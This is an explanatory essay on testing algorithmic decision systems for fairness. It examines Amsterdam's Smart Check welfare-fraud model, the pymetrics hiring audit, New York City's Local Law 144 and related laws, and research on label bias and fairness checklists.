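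A biased label is especially damaging because the developer uses it to fit the model and the auditor uses it again to test the model. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if labelling errors are more common in one group, a model that looks fair when tested against the labels will have true error rates that differ between groups. The difference grows as the model gets better at predicting the faulty labels.

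Some fairness findings hold even if the recorded outcomes are wrong. In the COMPAS data, 39% of white defendants had a recorded reoffence, and the tool rated 23% of the others as high risk, which is their recorded false positive rate. Suppose white defendants' true reoffending rate was 51%, the same as the recorded rate for Black defendants, because police missed some reoffending by white defendants but none by Black defendants. The formulas in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* would then put white defendants' true false positive rate between about 4% and 29%, depending on how the tool had rated the people police missed. Black defendants' false positive rate was nearly twice 23%, so it would still be higher. But white defendants' positive predictive value, the share of those rated high risk who reoffended, could be anything from 59% to 94%. The claim that a high-risk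 rating was equally predictive for both groups would hold only if the tool had rated nearly all the missed reoffenders as low risk.

An unrepresentative sample can undermine a fairness correction as well as a fairness measurement. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, simulated a lender that knew the outcomes only of loans it had approved. They set a cut-off for each of two groups so that creditworthy people in both had the same chance of approval. This worked among past borrowers, but among all applicants the disadvantaged group's cut-off was always too high. Past screening had approved mainly the group's safest-looking members, so a high cut-off seemed to exclude few creditworthy people. The researchers could reduce the error by reweighting the borrowers to resemble all applicants, which requires data on the people the lender rejected.

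The last row of the table matters even when every test of the scores is sound. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range and seldom changed a decision to match a score. Halving the model's errors in that range might have changed nothing for families. Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that a model's statistical properties generally have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people.

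### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam is one of the few organisations that have published enough for outsiders to follow one model through all the stages. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Officials wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The main account of the results is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a 2025 analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

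Being selected by Smart Check was a burden, unlike being selected for a job. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments could be delayed in the meantime. A flag did not mean rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for the model, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

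This difference also affects which mistakes an organisation can see. The hospital never learns which rejected applicants would have done well. Amsterdam could investigate the people its model flagged and count those who had done nothing wrong, so the errors that hurt innocent people were the easier ones to find.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been "investigation worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, so it might have carried over caseworkers' prejudices. More than 50% of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population, so the training sample was unlike the deployment population.

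The developers took more care over the predictors. They used 15, including previous benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. They also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. An audit that checked only the list of predictors would probably have passed the model.

The city then tried the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations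 do before adopting a model. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the model's pattern.

### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports published the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. These results give recorded base rates of 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, both close to the rate in the training data and far above 7%. The last two columns below therefore show what the same error rates would produce if 7% of each group deserved investigation.

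| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Dutch, base rate 7% | Non-Dutch, base rate 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | 27.2% | 45.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | 24.0% | 40.8% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not deserve investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | 88.6% | 90.8% |

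In the published figures, non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. Some disagreement between measures is unavoidable when base rates differ. An auditor would also be misled by applying the impact ratio as it is used in hiring. Dutch applicants' selection rate is 0.65 of non-Dutch applicants', which in hiring would suggest adverse impact against the Dutch, but in Amsterdam being selected was a disadvantage, so the lower rate favoured them.

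The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. It rejected the fourth as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. That is a reasonable choice for a burden, but the measure depends heavily on the base rate:

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Non-Dutch applicants' false positive rate was 70% higher than Dutch applicants'. Their false positive share, the city's own measure, was only about 30% higher because a smaller proportion of them were recorded as innocent. If the base rates had been equal, the gap in the city's measure would also have been 70%, and the gap on the fourth measure would have reversed.

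The 7% scenario is only an illustration, because it treats the caseworkers' flagging rate as the true base rate and assumes that error rates would stay the same, which they might not. It still shows how a fault in the first stage can affect the final fairness figure. If caseworkers had been too ready to label non-Dutch people investigation worthy, the recorded base rate would be too high, and the false positive share would make the model look fairer than it was.

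There is some evidence that Dutch enforcement records can have this fault. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis at UWV, the national benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. UWV is a different organisation, and the minister has asked for an investigation, so the finding is a reason to check Amsterdam's labels but not proof that they were biased.

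### The repair and the live pilot

The developers tried to close the gap by reweighing the training data by nationality and label. Afterwards, the false positive share was almost the same for people with Western and non-Western nationalities. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The repair worsened disparities that the city's chosen measure did not capture. It substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. The original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the repair left them even worse off by comparison. The city had not checked results for parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of, for example, migrant women.

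In 2023 the city used the repaired model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had reversed since the first trial. The model also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, although members of the team had wanted about another year to improve the model.

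The city's Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. A reader who saw only that claim would mistake the result of a check passed before the pilot for a description of how the model performed in use.

Stopping the pilot did not make the process fair either, because the city went back to caseworkers whose errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Other critics had objections that no result in the dependency table would resolve. The Participation Council, an advisory group that included welfare recipients, argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International* that the human rights organisation wants governments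 banned from using risk-profiling algorithms at all.

### What the pilot leaves unexplained

The case shows that an apparently successful repair did not work in use, and that a model could still produce gaps by nationality and gender when neither was a predictor. It does not show why the gaps reversed.

The cut-off explains part of the failure. Lighthouse Reports concludes that it was too low, which is unsurprising for a model trained on data where more than half the cases were positive. A higher cut-off would have meant fewer investigations. It might also have changed the gaps, but nobody has shown that it would have removed them.

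Another possibility is that the reweighing overcorrected. That could explain the reversal for nationality, which was its target. It is a weaker explanation for the reversal between men and women, because the city had not tried to correct that gap.

The applicants may have changed, because the first trial covered 2021 and early 2022, partly during the pandemic. Chance may have contributed too. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the difference would not be statistically significant (z = 1.4). If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the relative gap would be the same, but it would be significant (z = 2.1). A percentage difference is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

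The reviewers' judgements could also have produced the reversal. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 40 in each group have done nothing that deserves investigation. If reviewers clear all 40 of these Dutch applicants but only 30 of the 40 non-Dutch ones, the records will show more wrongful flags for the Dutch. Harsher treatment of non-Dutch people would then look like bias in their favour. The same error could have distorted the figures for caseworkers. There is no direct evidence that it did, but ruling it out would require a second review by people who could not see applicants' nationality.

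Sources disagree about the design of the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Pulitzer Center writes that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. The dates also differ, with Lighthouse Reports giving June to August and the register April to July. The disagreement about human review matters more, because without that review the city would have had little independent evidence about applications the model did not flag.

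Finally, when the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its own division of the data into training and test samples. Its new figures for the reweighed model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were substantively the same. Without a record of which cases the model was trained on, nobody can be sure that a recalculated test result excludes them. This weakens the evidence that the repair worked, but it affects the pilot results much less because they came from new applications. The hospital could avoid the problem by saving a list of the record numbers in each sample when it divides the data.

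### When the training data are hidden

Amsterdam owned its model and shared far more about it than most vendors do. Suppose the hospital instead buys a résumé screener built on a general language model. The vendor may refuse to describe the training data, or may not know what the language model's developer used. The hospital then can't tell whose data or what labels the model was trained on, or which versions the developer rejected.

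Written disclosures often fail to fill the gap. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 fact sheets that vendors had completed for American local governments. The products were not specifically hiring tools. Twenty-two sheets disclosed little or nothing about training data, and 21 gave no performance results. Of those 21, 18 named a measure without giving a number. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Some officials found the sheets useful for starting a conversation with a vendor, but the sheets are a poor substitute for a test.

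The hospital can still test the screener without knowing how it was built, by scoring recent applicants and comparing selection rates by group. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses an extreme form of this approach, relying only on the answers an auditor collects from a model and ignoring whatever the company reports about itself.

To check accuracy, the hospital needs outcomes from its own staff, so its own label matters more than the vendor's hidden one. If the model learned from another employer's prejudiced ratings, comparing its scores with a sound measure of how the hospital's technicians perform could reveal the prejudice. The check fails if that measure comes from supervisors who share the prejudice.

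An auditor can also write test cases with known answers. *Can AI Judge You?* used 210 résumés for 14 jobs, each with a known pattern of required and preferred qualifications, and had 15 experts check the job descriptions and the intended ranking of paired résumés. Four language models showed little or no bias linked to names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. But numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did, and when a model compared two résumés, their order affected which one it chose. A buyer could find and fix such problems without seeing any training data.

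Invented résumés cannot replace data on real applicants. If the test résumés are public, the language model may have been trained on them, so the hospital should write new ones and keep them private.

Sometimes the vendor has useful data but can't legally share personal records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a solution used in Amsterdam. The journalists sent code to the city, and officials ran it on the real data and returned only totals for each group. A vendor could do the same for a buyer's auditor. The auditor would have to trust the vendor to run the code properly on the right records, though careless errors would be easier to spot if the auditor asked for overlapping totals that should agree.

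Monitoring can replace some of the missing evidence over time, but only for an employer with enough applicants. A small clinic would have to rely on pooled results from similar employers, which a software update could make out of date.

Outside tests also seldom identify the cause of a gap. If the screener selects too few women, the hospital can't tell whether the model had too few examples of women, learned from biased labels or penalised a proxy such as a career break. It could test the effect of a career break by adding one to otherwise identical résumés. The hospital can change its instructions or cut-off, ask the vendor for a repair, or stop using the product, but the vendor would have to choose better labels or a more representative training sample.

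## Whether checklists and audits change practice

An organisation can complete a fairness checklist without changing its model. To find out whether checklists make models fairer, a researcher would have to compare organisations that use them with similar ones that don't, or compare one organisation's models before and after it starts using them. Less direct evidence comes from developers' accounts of their work, an audit of a hiring company, and a New York City law that made audits compulsory.

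### What developers want from a checklist

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes work with 48 practitioners, mostly product managers, data scientists and engineers, from 12 technology companies. The researchers began with interviews and a draft checklist that covered the stages from planning a system to changing it after launch. In workshops, participants marked which items would be easy or hard to carry out and suggested changes, and the researchers revised the list after each of two rounds.

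Most participants said fairness work was improvised and depended on someone noticing a problem and being willing to annoy colleagues who wanted to release the product. One participant called this being the "annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried that doing it would hurt their careers. Participants hoped a checklist would make raising problems part of the job. They wanted it to fit the points where teams already paused, include examples, and be adaptable to each product. Many thought it would work only if senior managers backed it.

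The participants' main fear was that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking and then believe the product was fair. One participant wanted each manager to get a green, yellow or red rating for fairness every quarter, while another warned that any item with a numerical target would be easy to game. The final checklist therefore sets no thresholds and tells teams to define their own fairness criteria, though a team could still choose a criterion it already meets.

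Participants expected to find it especially hard to consult the people a system affects and to monitor fairness after release. Several said their teams tracked revenue or speed in released products but not fairness, even when they had tested for it beforehand. A busy team is therefore most likely to skip questions 13 to 15 on the hospital's list.

Checklists have had mixed results in other fields. Airline pilots skipped items that they thought other checks had covered, and some surgeons at first refused to use surgical checklists, but nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced the checklists. Madaio and colleagues think a fairness checklist is more like those in structural engineering, which make sure that people have met and discussed the risks, but they found little research on whether those work. They planned to pilot their own checklist with teams. Their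 study records what practitioners hoped and feared, so it can't show whether the checklist would make a model fairer.

### The audit of pymetrics

Four computer scientists from Northeastern University audited the hiring company pymetrics in the summer of 2020 and described the work in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). The company scores applicants on how they play twelve computer games. For each job, the client typically has 50 to 100 of its best current employees play the games, and the software learns to tell them apart from other players. The company then tests the model on a separate set of players, usually more than 10,000, who have stated their sex and ethnicity. Pymetrics promised to release only models with an impact ratio of at least 0.80 at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles.

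The auditors checked that promise by reading the source code and running their own tests:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code calculate impact ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups? | Yes |
| Do the models use sex or ethnicity as predictors? | No |
| Could a client get a biased model released by supplying manipulated data on its employees? | The auditors tried and failed |
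| Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model? | The software did not prevent it, but staff reviewed every model by hand |
| Could the way the company prepares its data distort the fairness test? | Some groups had more missing data than others, but different ways of filling the gaps barely changed the result |

The manual review used a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a second data scientist had to approve the answers. The company could have automated much of the review but wanted staff to document and justify their choices. The auditors judged the review a reasonable safeguard, though they did not report how many mistakes it had caught.

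The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but the audit left out much of what an employer would need to know. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as a standard of fairness or to test combined groups such as Black men. They also didn't examine whether the games measure useful abilities, whether those abilities matter for the job, or how the models performed after release. Similar selection rates don't show that the scores were any good, although pymetrics did set a minimum for predictive performance. The auditors also couldn't directly check whether the players in the fairness test resembled future applicants.

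There are obvious reasons to doubt the audit's independence, since pymetrics paid for it and four of the company's employees are co-authors of the paper. According to the paper, these employees contributed to its background, design and discussion but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. To protect the audit's independence, the auditors received the money as a grant to their university before they delivered any findings, kept their tests secret from the company, and published the contract and budget. They could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix a problem. They argue that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them.

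These precautions make a dishonest answer to the five questions less likely, but the company had agreed on the scope before the audit began, and that scope may have excluded the most damaging questions. Because pymetrics passed, the audit also provides no evidence of what a company does after failing one.

### What New York's law measures

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The law's text, published on intro.nyc, defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation that includes at least a test for disparate impact. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires auditors to calculate at least the selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity,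 and for combinations of the two. The pymetrics audit had left out the combinations. The employer must publish a summary and notify applicants. The law doesn't require the employer to change anything if the results are bad, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose men's and women's scores are normally distributed with the same median, but the standard deviation is 10 points for men and 8 for women. Half of each group scores above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of women's rate to men's of 1.00. If the employer interviews only people who score at least 12.8 points above the median, it selects 10%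 of men and 5.5% of women, a ratio of 0.55.

Compared with the fifteen questions, the law's requirements are narrow:

| Question | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| 1–8. The training data and the model | Nothing |
| 9. Does the test sample resemble future applicants? | Records from real use if there are enough, but the auditor may pool employers or use artificial data |
| 10. Is it a lagged sample? | Nothing explicit, though records from real use are usually newer than the training data |
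| 11. Do scores over- or under-predict the outcome for any group? | Nothing |
| 12. Does the model select one group at a substantially lower rate? | Yes for tools that select people, but for scores only at the median |
| 13. Are the applicants and the job still like those in the test? | A new audit every year, which may reveal a change in selection rates |
| 14–15. Later accuracy and recruiters' use of the scores | Nothing |

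The law therefore deals directly with one question and touches on three others. The employer must tell applicants which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses, but needs no evidence that these are relevant to the job. Auditors can do more if they choose. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, describes how they added checks on governance and risk because they thought a selection-rate calculation alone might be unreliable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the model, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

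According to the guidance, the law doesn't apply when an employer searches a résumé bank for people to contact, because those people haven't applied for a specific job. The Danish recommendation model that favoured men would probably have been exempt for that reason. A tool used on applicants is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law would apply if the hospital gave the score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and the letter 25%, but not if it gave the score 45% and the interview 55%, even though the score would then count for more.

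### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how employers responded in the law's first months. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found audits from 18 of 391 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

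This does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have decided that theirs didn't meet the definition. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 thought the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check such a decision, and the researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where the absence of an audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law.

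Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit could help the claimant. Several auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed impact ratios below 0.80 for two groups. Another told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. This changed its hiring practice, but whether the change made hiring fairer depends on how the employer chose people instead.

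The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.80. Employers had left out another fifth of the ratios, as the rules allow for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The later study of 116 audits by Gerchick and colleagues was less favourable, finding at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of them. The figures are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

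The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and transcribing the audits, but found them for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies by revenue. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a 2024 report, and some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Some employers posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one. Several employers' reports contained identical figures, probably because they drew on the same analysis. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published report in which it had failed a tool. Employers may have withheld any failing reports, so their absence doesn't by itself prove that the auditor was lenient.

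DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a state audit of the law's first two years, in which the auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The city also relied on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to its information line never reached the right department. The department agreed to make most of the recommended changes.

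### Laws elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act will go much further than New York's law. Galdón-Clavell explains that, besides its rules on training data, the Act requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release for high-risk hiring systems. These duties correspond to questions 13 to 15, which New York's law barely covers. Like the rules on training data, they will not apply until 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

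Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment and to require employers to give notice when they use it. The amendments took effect on 1 January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). They do not require employers to test the AI, although an employer accused of discrimination might want test results.

Colorado lawmakers weakened the state's AI requirements before they took effect. The original act would have required annual impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent harm. Its replacement drops both but retains duties to disclose AI use and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks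 for at least twelve more months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The October draft of the rules kept the January date, and state officials offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

California's rules on automated decisions, made under its consumer privacy act, start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that many systems may fall outside them because the act applies only to certain businesses. An employer that hires in several states therefore can't assume that an audit for New York would satisfy the other states' rules.

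### Box-ticking, paid auditors and late audits

New York's experience supports the fear of box-ticking. An employer can comply with an audit based largely on other employers' data, for different jobs, and then carry on as before. But even thin documents are worth having. The state's auditors could show that the city's reviews were poor only because both had access to the same 32 reports. In Barcelona, by contrast, the auditors couldn't trace the cause of the gaps in shortlisting because the agency had never recorded the analysts' searches or reasons. A checklist that made staff write these down would have been useful even if they resented it.

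A written answer is useful only if somebody competent reads it and can act on it. Participants in Madaio and colleagues' study saw a formal list as a way for junior staff to raise a problem without seeming to be troublemakers. One recalled that teams at their company used to release products with accessibility faults but would now delay the release. This is one person's recollection from a different field, but it suggests that a list can strengthen an internal critic's position once managers accept that a bad answer may stop a release.

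The client's control over the auditor's work is probably a bigger problem than payment. The pymetrics auditors could protect themselves from pressure over the results, but they were still limited by the narrow scope they had agreed to. In New York, the employer chooses the auditor, may decide that the law doesn't apply, and can withhold an unfavorable report at the risk of a modest fine. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep every report in a public archive. They also want published rules for deciding when a tool passes. These measures would make it harder to hide failures, but would do little about biased labels or irrelevant predictors unless the law also required auditors to look for them.

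A harder objection to answer is that audits begin after an institution has chosen its objective. The pymetrics auditors took each client's choice of its best employees as given, and New York's law doesn't require an audit to examine what a tool predicts. A checklist can start earlier. The one designed with practitioners begins with questions about what a system is for and whom it might harm, when a team could still decide not to build it. But the people filling in the checklist may not have the power to make that decision. One participant described being paid "to go fast" in a business where competitors released something new every week.

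Records need standard questions to be comparable, but developers want questions adapted to their own product. The hospital could use both kinds. It could report the same core figures every year, including selection rates at its actual cut-off, the number of applicants whose group is unknown, and the software version, and then add its own questions about technicians' ratings and laboratory tests. If it also decided in advance which answers would lead it to stop using the model, and who could order this, the checklist would be much harder to treat as paperwork.
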